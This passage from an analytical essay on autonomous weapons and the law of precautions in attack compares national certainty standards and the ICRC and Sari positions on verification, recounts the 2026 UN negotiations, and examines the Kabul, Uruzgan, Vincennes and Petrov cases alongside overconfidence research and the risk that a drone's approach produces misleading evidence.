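| Norway | Attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful | Passes this minimum |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty | Probably fails |
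| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than speculation | Depends on the evidence and on what the commander believes |
| Schmitt and Schauss | Certainty that varies with the military advantage and the risk from a mistake | Depends on the threat and on who might be hurt |

The British and ICRC standards apply partly to different decisions. Under the ICRC commentary, an attacker with slight doubt has to look again, while the British manual covers when doubt protects an object from attack. An armed force could apply both by looking again while slight doubt remains and another look is feasible, and holding fire if substantial doubt remains at the end. Critics reject the "slight doubt" standard because intelligence in war is rarely complete, especially when fighters hide among civilians. That criticism is weaker when looking again is easy. However, the standard can't serve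 as a stopping rule by itself, because a series of imperfect looks never raises a probability to 1.

Norway's standard is the only one that can be stated directly as a probability, and it is a minimum. An aircraft that attacked every vehicle with a 0.51 probability of being a military target would meet the standard, but on average 49 of every 100 attacks would hit lorries.

Schmitt and Schauss's view resembles the earlier break-even calculation, in which a more valuable target lowered the certainty needed for an attack. It is open to the same objection on the lorry driver's behalf. Their view can also require more certainty, for example if the vehicle might be a full bus. Its supporters can reasonably say that commanders already think this way, and that a single figure would be too strict for a launcher about to fire and too lax for an empty launcher in a crowded street. But software needs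 a figure or a formula, so whoever enters 0.95 is making a legal judgement as well as a technical one. A reviewer should ask who made that judgement and which manual they applied.

### The ICRC's case for judging before launch

The person who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific object it hits. The people responsible must therefore judge every possible strike before they activate the weapon, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025, reissued 2026).

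Its argument begins with the claim that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the rules work only through human decisions. Article 57 is accordingly addressed to "those who plan or decide". A machine can do technical tasks such as sensing and measuring, but people must decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's process is good enough for the attack to be lawful, and they remain accountable for both decisions. The ICRC adds that the legal definitions depend on context and values and cannot be wholly reduced to a formula. For example, a lorry that carries shells one day and flour the next looks the same on both days, so a stored description of its shape could not settle whether it is a military objective.

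By definition, nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, and the user probably won't know what will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. If people have to make the legal assessment, they can only make it before activating the weapon. The ICRC therefore holds that each strike is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It compares this with the law on mines, where several of the rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment somebody lays the mine.

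This means the commander must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. That might be possible for an aircraft that spends twenty minutes searching an empty stretch of sea for warships, but nobody could do it for one free to roam a city for six hours. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons to certain types of target, places without civilians, and set areas, periods and numbers of strikes, with a person able to step in and switch them off. Forces already accept many of these limits in practice. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene.

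This assessment is harder when a weapon chooses its own observations, because its next position depends on what it has just seen. The commander therefore has to foresee the search as well as the strike. The ICRC recommends prohibiting any autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It considers this prohibition especially relevant to machine learning that can change how a weapon works after activation.

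### Sari's case for finishing the duty after launch

Sari agrees that the law binds people throughout, but he argues that they can't complete verification at activation. The duty is to verify a particular object, and when an operator launches a weapon to find its own target, there is no particular object to verify yet. Part of the verification therefore has to wait until the weapon finds one, and the weapon itself has to do that part.

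He works this out for two configurations. The first is modelled on Harpy, which homes in on hostile radar emissions. The second is an imagined version of SPICE-250, a bomb that recognises targets with a camera. This version searches an area for several kinds of target whose positions are unknown at launch.

| Step | Part of the duty | Harpy | SPICE-250 in the imagined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which kinds of object are lawful targets | Legal characterisation | People choose hostile air-defence radars | People choose, for example, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns |
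| Build the target profile and set the certainty required | Legal characterisation | People | People, who also set the order of priority |
| Search and detect | Gathering information | Machine | Machine |
| Compare what it finds with the profile | Judging reliability | Machine, against a library of signals | Machine, against learned visual features |
| Choose among several matches | Target selection | No ranking described; it engages a match | Machine ranks them and divides the attack |
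| Keep hold of the chosen object | Individuation | Hardly needed | Machine tracks it until impact |
| Make the final confirmation | Individuation | Machine | Machine |

Harpy has to do little of the required verification, for two reasons. It recognises a target by its hostile radar emission, which is also what puts the object in the category people approved, so a match leaves little to interpret. It also attacks as soon as it confirms the match, so it doesn't have to tell the target apart from other objects for long.

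The imagined SPICE-250 does more of the verification that the law requires. Its learned visual features are proxies for the legally relevant ones, so the quality of its verification depends on how well the two correspond. It must also track the object from detection to impact, or it may apply its evidence to the wrong vehicle. Sari's third concern is the maker's claim that the weapon learns the characteristics of its targets. If the weapon changed the target profile or the required certainty by itself, it would begin to change the legal category that people had approved instead of applying it. This concern depends on how one reads the maker's advertisement, which describes learning before the strike. If a weapon did change its target profile in flight, the ICRC would have reason to call it unpredictable and therefore unlawful.

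The circling aircraft is closer to the imagined SPICE-250 than to Harpy, because the tube it looks for is only indirect evidence of a launcher. The choice of viewpoint also affects the evidence available for judging the match, so a reviewer using Sari's method should examine the search and the recognition program together.

### Where the two positions really differ

Sari argues, against the ICRC, that technical tasks cannot be neatly separated from legal ones. A machine that collects images and compares them with a profile to a set level of confidence is, he says, doing two of the things that Article 57 requires. He adds that if people must complete every legal assessment before launch, and nobody can verify the particular object by then, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. On Sari's argument,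 those who reject it must give up the claim that legal assessments can never pass to a machine.

Sari also argues that the Article's wording allows for machines. It addresses people but does not prescribe the instruments they may use, and he reads the French text as not limited to natural persons. Another objection concerns the Protocol's rule that, in case of doubt, attackers must presume that a person, or an object normally in civilian use, is civilian. "Doubt" may seem to require a human mind. Sari replies that a machine implements the rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence is too low. Whether the required confidence is high enough is then a question about the system and its programming.

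*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) gives a further reason to reject a strict division. Heller argues that these weapons don't decide anything, because they execute targeting rules that people wrote. He also thinks that complying with the law requires less human understanding than critics suppose, and that bias, fear and fatigue often distort soldiers' judgement. The ICRC also says that the decision to attack is always human, but it concludes that people must make the legal assessment themselves. Heller uses the same premise to argue against objecting to machine targeting as such. His comparison with soldiers is fair, but it doesn't show that a particular weapon performs better than they do, and he only predicts that machines will eventually comply better.

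The ICRC could answer this dilemma by arguing that if people establish before launch that anything matching the profile, in that area and during that hour, will be a military objective, they have arguably verified each strike in advance, and the match is only a technical step. This works fairly well for a known type of hostile radar on an isolated hill, but badly when the machine has to judge whether a half-hidden shape is good enough evidence that a vehicle is a launcher. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much judgement the machine has to exercise in making the match. Both approaches could permit a tightly limited use of Harpy. For an aircraft that searches a town and picks its own viewpoints, the ICRC's approach would probably rule out the launch, while Sari's would make its lawfulness depend on how well the machine could verify what it found.

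The ICRC's position guards against launching after little preparation and relying on the software to verify the target later. Sari's position leaves that possibility open but sets a limit. If people can feasibly carry out part of the verification with greater confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. On that reasoning, a program that refers a decision to the operator only when its probability estimate is between 0.4 and 0.6 would be hard to justify if the radio works and the operator can usually tell a launcher from a lorry. Sari would allow full delegation only if the military disadvantage of human checking far outweighed the protection it provided, the machine could meet the required certainty, and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

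The timing also affects proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC requires the commander to assess this in advance for every possible strike. Sari answers that nobody can weigh the harm to a family behind the vehicle before knowing which vehicle the weapon will attack, and where. He sees three ways to comply:

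- The weapon can send what it has found to a person, which takes time.
- It can make the assessment itself, for which he considers present AI too unsophisticated.
- It can withdraw whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful, since civilian property is present in many places.

The last option works only if the machine can recognise when the problem arises, and so does the American directive's requirement that a system stop or ask in some circumstances. The systems in SIPRI's 2017 survey could not recognise civilians near a target. Unless the aircraft uses some of its looks to check the surroundings, a rule to withdraw would rarely take effect.

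### The UN text and the 2026 review conference

The UN expert group's text of 5 June 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons combined with other technology so that together they can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by a human operator. The "and" means that a system must do all three to count. This excludes missiles that people aim at a chosen target. Some delegations fear that it also creates a loophole, because a system might fall outside the definition if a person merely clicked "approve" on every target it proposed. Sari would return to "select and engage", with selection defined broadly enough to include identification.

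The later paragraphs matter more for verification. According to Sari, they require users to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The text calls for human judgement and control at a level that suits the circumstances, without requiring constant direct control. It also calls for a human to ensure "assessment of legal obligations", especially those connected with the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. That phrase could mean that a person must make the assessment, as the ICRC maintains, or that a person must answer for an assessment made partly by a machine. The text doesn't specify which of the four parts of verification a machine may perform, so both camps could accept it and still disagree about the circling aircraft.

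In an August 2026 paper, the ICRC called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature. That rule would let the aircraft search for launchers but not for lorries carrying shells. In a companion paper, ICRC (2026) warned of the danger that weapons targeting people pose to wounded, sick and surrendering fighters, whom the law protects although they may have been lawful targets minutes earlier.

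The weapons convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference settled on the verb "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

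Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. Their proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. But a month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

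The June wording is therefore still a draft, and Article 57 still binds armed forces as each interprets it. Until states agree on something more precise, which could take until 2028 or longer, Norway and France could fly the same aircraft over the same road and require different levels of certainty before it attacks.

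## What more information has done for military decisions

An attacker has to reach whatever level of certainty a national manual requires. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in a collection from the UN's disarmament office that machines could eventually do this better than soldiers (UNODA, 2017).

### Arkin's case for a machine that can wait

Suppose a car speeds towards a soldier at a checkpoint. The driver may be a bomber or a father taking a sick child to hospital. A few more seconds would probably show which, but if the driver is a bomber, the soldier will die waiting. Arkin argues that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire while the identification is doubtful and let the car come closer to make sure, even though a bomber would destroy it.

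With the values used for the launcher, a correct attack counts as 10, while hitting a civilian counts as −100. If the soldier's own death also counts as −100, the soldier does best to shoot once the probability of a bomber passes 0.48. If a robot takes the soldier's place and its loss counts as only −5, this threshold rises to 0.87. The robot also gains time to look again, which may make shooting unnecessary.

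Arkin also argues that robots may carry better sensors than people have and can combine information from more sources before firing. They don't feel fear or anger, and engineers could build them to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress distort or ignore information that contradicts their beliefs. He adds that a robot working beside soldiers could report their violations, and its presence alone might prevent some.

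He presents all this as a forecast. In 2017 he thought that software able to apply ethical rules in battle was probably a decade or two away. His own prototype, the "ethical governor", blocks any attack that breaks a prohibition taken from the law or the rules of engagement, and permits an attack only if a human commander has required it. But such a program applies its rules to a description of the scene. If the recognition software has described a water container as a bomb, the governor has no separate way to detect the error.

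Waiting or moving closer helps only if a sensor can detect the missing fact, the system interprets it correctly, and the owner is willing to lose the machine. Two American strikes in Afghanistan are a good test of the argument because the people watching by drone were in no danger.

### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021 an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed three men and seven children. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. The strike cell, the team in Qatar responsible for the drone strike, was trying to prevent another such attack.

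General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that the cell and leaders at the airport had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence in 36 hours. Some reports conflicted with the drone footage, but several mentioned a white Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that the military linked to the local branch of Islamic State, and at 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived there. The Americans followed it for eight hours. Men got in and out, collected a bag, unloaded jugs at an office and later loaded the boot. At 4:51 p.m. the car backed into a yard about three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit it at 4:53.

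The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and the building with the jugs housed an aid organisation's office. Analysts had judged one package to be explosives because of its size and how carefully he handled it, according to Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. The handover of a computer bag also looked suspicious because the airport attackers had used one, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports.

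Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the habit of fitting each new fact to one explanation without considering others. He told reporters that the same intelligence could also be read as benign (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

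Bayes' rule shows how eight hours of such evidence can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car has a 0.1 probability of carrying a bomb before watchers see five suspicious acts, such as careful loading. If the acts are independent, a watcher who assumes that 90% of bombers and 80% of innocent drivers would do each one should raise the probability only to 0.17. A second watcher, who assumes that each act is three times as likely from a bomber, should raise it to 0.96. After ten such acts, the first watcher would reach only 0.27, while the second would be almost certain. The same footage can therefore justify leaving the car alone or attacking it, depending on what the watcher assumes about innocent people.

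McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that the cell had no time to study the pattern of life around the target. Both statements can be true, because the cell had watched the car for eight hours but the yard where the children died for only about two minutes. When Said's team reviewed the video later, they found a child visible two minutes before the launch. Said called this "100% not obvious" and said a viewer would have had to be looking for it. The cell reported two men, one in the car and one outside. It was focused on what the car would do next, which was also what it had spent the extra hours trying to work out.

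A list of aid offices and more input from the support teams might have helped more than another hour of video. The military learned only later that the building with the jugs housed an aid office. The support teams could see the operation but could add context only through a secure chat. Said recommended wider sharing of information and better checks for civilians. He also recommended having someone on the strike team play devil's advocate, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*.

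McKenzie and Said gave different accounts of where the error began. McKenzie said the intelligence on this car was wrong, though he still thought the first compound was a real Islamic State site, because militants launched rockets from it the next day. Said thought the intelligence was probably correct and the failure was in linking it to a particular house and car. The law of verification depends on that step, and extra cameras would not have checked it. The military never found the Corolla the reports were about.

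The strike produced a larger fireball than a missile of that type should have, and officials at first took this as confirmation of their mistaken belief that the car carried bombs. Later analysis pointed to a propane tank behind the car.

Said warned against drawing wider conclusions from a defensive strike carried out under time pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* calls the findings remarkably narrow and says they challenge the drone programme's basic methods. Said's warning is fair about the time pressure, but people can misread an ordinary errand even without a deadline.

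### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010 American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing up to 23 of them and injuring 12. The commander of a special forces team on the ground had waited for several hours while a Predator drone watched the convoy, and he believed that insurgents in the vehicles were trying to outflank his men.

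Major General Timothy McHale led the official investigation. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) credits the commander with "tactical patience", meaning that he let the situation develop before acting. The fault lay in the information he received. The Predator crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, while poorly run command posts did not give him the evidence that it was no threat. He didn't clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. Four officers received reprimands, which usually end a career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

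Waiting had little value because the people in between filtered the results. The investigators also criticised the special operations headquarters for at first refusing to report that civilians had probably died, although drone video showed women and children at the scene (Stars and Stripes, *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*).

Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, studied transcripts of the Americans' conversations during the operation. He argues that they had already decided a strike was desirable and then searched the video for what would make it lawful. They needed to identify weapons, "military aged males" and movement that they could describe as flanking. They also had to address the possible presence of women and children, and they dismissed it. Holder argues that these criteria directed their attention, so they never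 seriously asked whether the passengers might be something other than insurgents. He does not claim that they knew the passengers were civilians.

McHale blamed the failure on poor training, reporting and command, so better training should help if he was right. If Holder is right, competent staff could repeat the error, because each of them would be looking for facts that permit an attack. Holder concedes that one case can't show how common this is, but he notes that the investigators treated most of the behaviour as normal practice. His explanation also fits the software described earlier, which values each look by its chance of raising the belief above the attack threshold. That program selected the more lenient camera setting even though it has no fear, anger or wish to attack.

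In both strikes the people watching were safe, but they were protecting others who were in danger. Arkin's robot at the checkpoint can wait because only the robot is at risk. If twenty soldiers stood behind it, waiting could endanger them. A weapon assigned to defend troops would have to give their lives some value, and its threshold for firing would fall for the same reason a frightened soldier's does.

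### The *Vincennes* and Stanislav Petrov

Arkin illustrates scenario fulfilment with the case of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had only minutes to identify the plane. They queried its transponder, a device that answers with an identifying code, and sent radio warnings.

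The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them and had sent a military code. The military code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment pointed there after the airliner had flown on. The airliner did not answer the warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it could not receive. Fogarty's team thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part.

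This case supports Arkin's argument more than Kabul or Uruzgan does. The sensors recorded the airliner's height correctly but people got it wrong, so software that used the recorded height directly would not have reported a descent. The software could still have attached the military code to the wrong aircraft. If it had a rule that counted silence as hostile, it would also have treated the unanswered warnings as evidence against the airliner.

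Stanislav Petrov's case seems to support the opposite conclusion. He was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov reported it as a false alarm. He later said that he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he had not fully trusted the new system. Ground radar then detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

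Petrov made his judgement before the radar could settle the matter, although people often describe this as a case in which a second source prevented a disaster. His judgement depended heavily on his prior belief that an attack was unlikely. If the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000 and the system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, an alarm would be real only about 1% of the time, even if the system never missed an attack. The radar was still a good check, because it is not affected by the sunlight on clouds that deceives a satellite. The drones over Kabul did not check one another independently, because they all showed the same errand from above.

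The *Vincennes* crew and Petrov both trusted their expectations over their instruments, but only Petrov's instrument was wrong. A machine that always relied on its sensors would have done well in 1988 and badly in 1983. To do well in both cases, it would need realistic estimates of how common attacks are and how often each sensor fails, even a sensor too new to have a record. Petrov could also explain that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, a reason that someone else could examine. A program could use that reason only if its designers had included the likely size of an attack in its model.

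### More accurate or only more confident

Information helps armies win. Goldsmith and Hodges (1987), in *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, a study for the research institute RAND, found a strong link between successful reconnaissance and successful attacks in the US Army's training battles. This may be partly because units that scout well also fight well. The exercises also tested whether units found an enemy that was certainly there, so the results do not measure whether information helps armies spare civilians, such as a lorry driver.

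*Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (Oskamp, 1965) measured the accuracy and confidence of 32 people, including clinical psychologists, as they read a patient's history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 questions, each with five possible answers. Their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, compared with 20% for guessing, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%. They had formed a picture of the patient from the early material, and the later material added detail without making that picture more accurate.

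Oskamp studied psychologists judging a written case, not a strike cell, and his material may have contained little that answered his questions. But watching a car from above also reveals little about what is inside its boot. His experiment suggests a check for the circling aircraft, in which testers plot the software's stated probability and its actual success rate against the number of looks. If the probability keeps rising while the success rate stays level, the extra looks are only making an attack easier to justify.

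### Software that combines the evidence

Armed forces now use decision-support systems, programs that analyse information and recommend actions to people. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir. It draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Palantir says the product can answer users' questions in plain English and alert them when conditions they have set are met. Clearview AI has a narrower product that recognises faces. The company claims to hold 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, and has offered its services to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues say the overall reliability of Clearview AI's product remains unclear.

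These tools might have found the aid office in Kabul by combining a map with the drone video, but they might also have made the mistake faster. An alert for "white Corolla at a known militant compound" would have picked out Ahmadi's car at 8:52 a.m., and what happened next would have depended on how the software and its users treated the alert. Arkin is right that machines can combine more sources than people can, but the cell's difficulty was deciding which of its 60 reports concerned this car.

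In the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel argues that one program may merge several analyses that people used to do separately, leaving the user to approve or reject a single proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is a particular danger when the output matches what the user already expects. In Uruzgan, for instance, a screen label marking the convoy as hostile would have matched the ground commander's view and given him less reason to question the Predator crew.

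Holland Michel cites some estimates that software could cut hours of searching and analysis to minutes, and minutes to seconds. But the ICRC says that slowing down is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, and it wants users to have time to think and the means to check the output against another source. The means to check may be more important, since the commander in Uruzgan had several hours and the convoy was still attacked because no one gave him a different account of it. The ICRC also thinks that relying on a single program's output is unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to assess all available information.

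The evidence on these systems up to 2026 is weak relative to the amount of debate about them. Wood and colleagues list the main concerns, including automation bias, a bias towards taking action, and additional civilian casualties. But they rely largely on companies' descriptions of the products, and neither they nor the ICRC give measured error rates from actual targeting. A supplier who claims that its software makes strikes more accurate should therefore show how often the software was right, how often its users were right without it, and how often they overruled it correctly.

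### Intention, civilian status and surrender

A camera records shapes and movements, but whether an attack is lawful can depend on facts that have no fixed appearance. The people watching the Uruzgan convoy could estimate sex and rough age from the air, so they used "military aged male" as a substitute for "fighter". They saw the vehicles turn and called it flanking. Seeing someone carry a weapon can also mislead observers, since the ICRC points out that some people, such as police officers, carry weapons legitimately. A sharper image improves the estimate of a person's age but doesn't show which side they are on.

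Recognising surrender is harder still. The law forbids attacking a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) accepts for the sake of argument that a weapon can tell a tank from a civilian lorry, and asks whether it could also tell when the tank's crew had surrendered. Sparrow, a philosopher, addresses the ethics and leaves legality to lawyers.

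Recognising surrender is difficult partly because the weapon has to perceive what people are doing as well as what they are, for example that they have dropped their rifles, left cover and raised their hands. The larger difficulty is that the signals vary between countries and types of unit, so the weapon has to recognise the intention behind them. Sparrow finds three intentions in an act of surrender. Soldiers intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control, they intend the enemy to see this, and they intend to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent or unreasonable. If they are sincere, the signal itself changes their status, just as saying "I promise" creates a promise. Soldiers may also pretend to surrender, so the weapon has to judge sincerity as well.

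Sparrow doesn't consider this impossible for a machine in principle, but in 2015 he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. How good a machine must be depends on the standard:

- It could match what soldiers actually achieve in battle, including the careless ones. Arkin defends this standard for the general duty to attack only combatants, since a machine that did better than soldiers would save lives.
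- It could match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. Sparrow thinks that people who base the rule on the rights of those surrendering should ask for at least this, because those soldiers are owed no less when a robot comes instead of a human.
- It could be almost perfect. A person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all, and there is no obvious upper limit to how well a machine might perform.

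Sparrow does not choose between them. If only deaths count, Arkin's standard is hard to reject, because any stricter one would keep a less dangerous machine out of use while soldiers went on making more mistakes. But the machine has to be compared with the soldiers or weapons it would actually replace. A loitering munition might replace no one if an army used it to attack places where the army would otherwise have sent nobody.

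One practical reply is to require a person's permission to attack. Sparrow answers that a weapon that requests permission only in doubtful cases will not do so when it has wrongly ruled out a surrender. If it must request permission every time, it is no longer autonomous and can't attack when the radio fails. John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, instead proposed letting such weapons attack only other machines, forces that are firing, or the enemy's weapons rather than the people using them. This would remove much of the problem, but Sparrow objects that it would also remove much of the weapon's military use, because enemy soldiers would stop firing whenever it came near. That loss may be acceptable to someone whose task is to limit the weapon.

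The part of Sparrow's argument about perception is weaker now because computer vision has improved greatly since 2015. For a common signal such as raised hands, Heller may also be right that obeying the law takes less human understanding than critics suppose. A program can hold fire whenever it detects that signal, without working out anybody's intention. Arkin's point about self-protection is most useful here, because an aircraft with no crew to protect can risk holding fire by mistake. The program would still miss signals its designers had not listed, and it might hold fire for people who were not surrendering.

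Suppose two people climb out of the suspected launcher and raise their arms. The aircraft can't take them prisoner, and Sparrow notes that if no unit is near enough to do so, they could lawfully rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. Armies that knew this might come to suspect that every surrender to a machine was false, which he thinks would be disastrous. More observation would not solve this, because the aircraft would already have detected the surrender and would still have no way to accept it.

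### Failures that a machine would share

Removing fear and fatigue would prevent some of these errors. Others came from assumptions, goals or missing sources, and engineers can build the same problems into software without noticing.

| Failure | Where it appeared | In an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting early to save oneself | The checkpoint example | Avoidable, unless the designers value the machine highly or it is protecting others |
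| Reporting a climb as a descent | *Vincennes* | Largely avoidable if the software uses the recorded height |
| Linking a report or signal to the wrong object | Kabul, *Vincennes* | Shared |
| Treating ordinary acts as signs of attack | Kabul | Shared if suspicious people labelled its training examples |
| Looking for whatever permits an attack | Uruzgan, on Holder's account | Shared if it scores looks by their chance of crossing a threshold |
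| Missing a child in the picture | Kabul | Possibly avoidable if part of the system always searches for people |
| Trusting a faulty sensor | Avoided by Petrov | Shared unless its model includes the fault |

The case of the child in the yard may be the best practical argument for using machines. Said's analysts could see the child because they knew what to look for and had time. Software could search every frame for people throughout an operation, even while the crew was focused on the car. But it could do this as an aid to a human crew, without any power to attack, so the example supports automatic checking more strongly than automatic firing.

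Owners may also be less willing to lose the machine than Arkin's argument assumes. During the Uruzgan operation, the commander of an AC-130, a crewed gunship, warned at 5:31 a.m. that it was at its fuel limit. It could stay for at most five more minutes unless it had a target to attack, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. An uncrewed aircraft would have faced the same limit. In Kabul, McKenzie said, the military lacked the resources to follow any other lead as closely as Ahmadi's car. A commander with six drones and 60 reports has reasons to keep each drone safe and move it on quickly, even though nobody is on board.

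## Harm done by the act of looking

A radar pulse or a low pass can reveal the aircraft to people nearby, who may then run, shoot or stay indoors. The earlier value-of-information calculation left out this effect and subtracted only fuel and time. A commander who keeps each drone safe and moves it on quickly is taking the effect into account.

### Exposure

A radar pulse weakens as it spreads out, and its echo weakens again on the way back. When the distance from the radar to a vehicle doubles, a receiver beside the vehicle picks up a quarter as much of the pulse, but the radar picks up only a sixteenth as much of the echo. Someone with a receiver can therefore often detect a radar from farther away than the radar can detect them. A camera sends out no signal, but getting a better picture may require flying close enough for people to hear the engine.

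If looking first exposes an aircraft to enemy fire, that risk can create pressure to attack without looking. At a 0.95 probability of a launcher, attacking at once was worth 4.5 on average and looking first was worth 8.05. Suppose an enemy could shoot the aircraft down during the look, before it can act, and the designers count its loss as −5. Attacking at once is then better if the chance of losing the aircraft is above 27%. If the aircraft carries expensive sensors and its loss counts as −50, that threshold drops to about 6%.

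Like time pressure, the danger makes an early attack the better choice only against vehicles that the software already rates highly. If the software rates a vehicle at 0.8, the aircraft should leave.

A pulse early in the search can also prevent later looks. If the enemy notices it in the second minute, the aircraft may have no safe opportunity to photograph the vehicle's bed in the tenth. Software that plans one look at a time won't account for this loss. A reviewer should check whether the planner's list of states includes "the aircraft has been noticed", because without that state the software can't calculate how many later looks a pulse may prevent.

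### How an approach produces its own evidence

From the ground, an armed aircraft coming closer to check looks much like one coming to attack. In the invented case, this could lead to an attack on a lorry as follows:

1. The software gives the vehicle a 0.8 probability of being a launcher and holds fire. It calculates that a low pass would be informative.
2. The driver, who is delivering pipes, sees an aircraft with a missile under its wing descending towards him.
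3. He accelerates towards the tunnel.
4. According to the software's stored figures, 80% of launcher crews drive off in this situation but only 20% of lorry drivers do. The odds of a launcher rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.
5. This is above the break-even point of 0.909 and the tunnel is close, so the aircraft attacks.

The arithmetic in the fourth step is correct, but the 20% figure may come from a place where no drone had ever attacked anyone. Where drones have killed people, perhaps 80% of lorry drivers would flee as well. The driver's flight would then provide no information, so the probability should stay at 0.8 and the aircraft should hold fire.

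For every 100 such vehicles, the software calculates that it will attack 64 launchers and 4 lorries, for an average gain of 2.4. It actually attacks 64 launchers and 16 lorries, for an average loss of 9.6. If it had stayed away and held fire, it would have attacked no lorries.

The loop can also repeat. The aircraft follows, the driver swerves off the road, and the software counts the swerve as a second sign of guilt. With the same figures, the odds rise to 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985. If a guard at the building site then fires at the aircraft, the software may record a hostile act, although he thought he was under attack. All three reactions have the same cause, so counting them separately repeats the mistake of treating several photographs of one load of pipes as independent evidence.

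To avoid mistaking fear of the aircraft for a sign that a vehicle is a launcher, engineers have to estimate how both lorry drivers and launcher crews react to each type of approach. If nobody has measured this, the software should give the reaction no weight. This would discard some real evidence, because launcher crews do have a reason to flee. But the aircraft can still look for features that don't depend on the driver's reaction, such as a launch tube on the vehicle's bed. A reviewer can also ask for a log of what the aircraft did just before each reaction it treated as suspicious.

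### Life under armed drones

People may suffer from being watched even if the aircraft never fires. The best-known field research on this is *Living Under Drones* (2012), by law clinics at Stanford and New York University. During nine months of research, they interviewed more than 130 people, including residents of North Waziristan, the part of Pakistan where American drones attacked most often. Residents said that drones circled day and night, and that they were constantly afraid because they couldn't tell whom the next missile would hit. Some avoided funerals and other gatherings, and some kept their children home from school.

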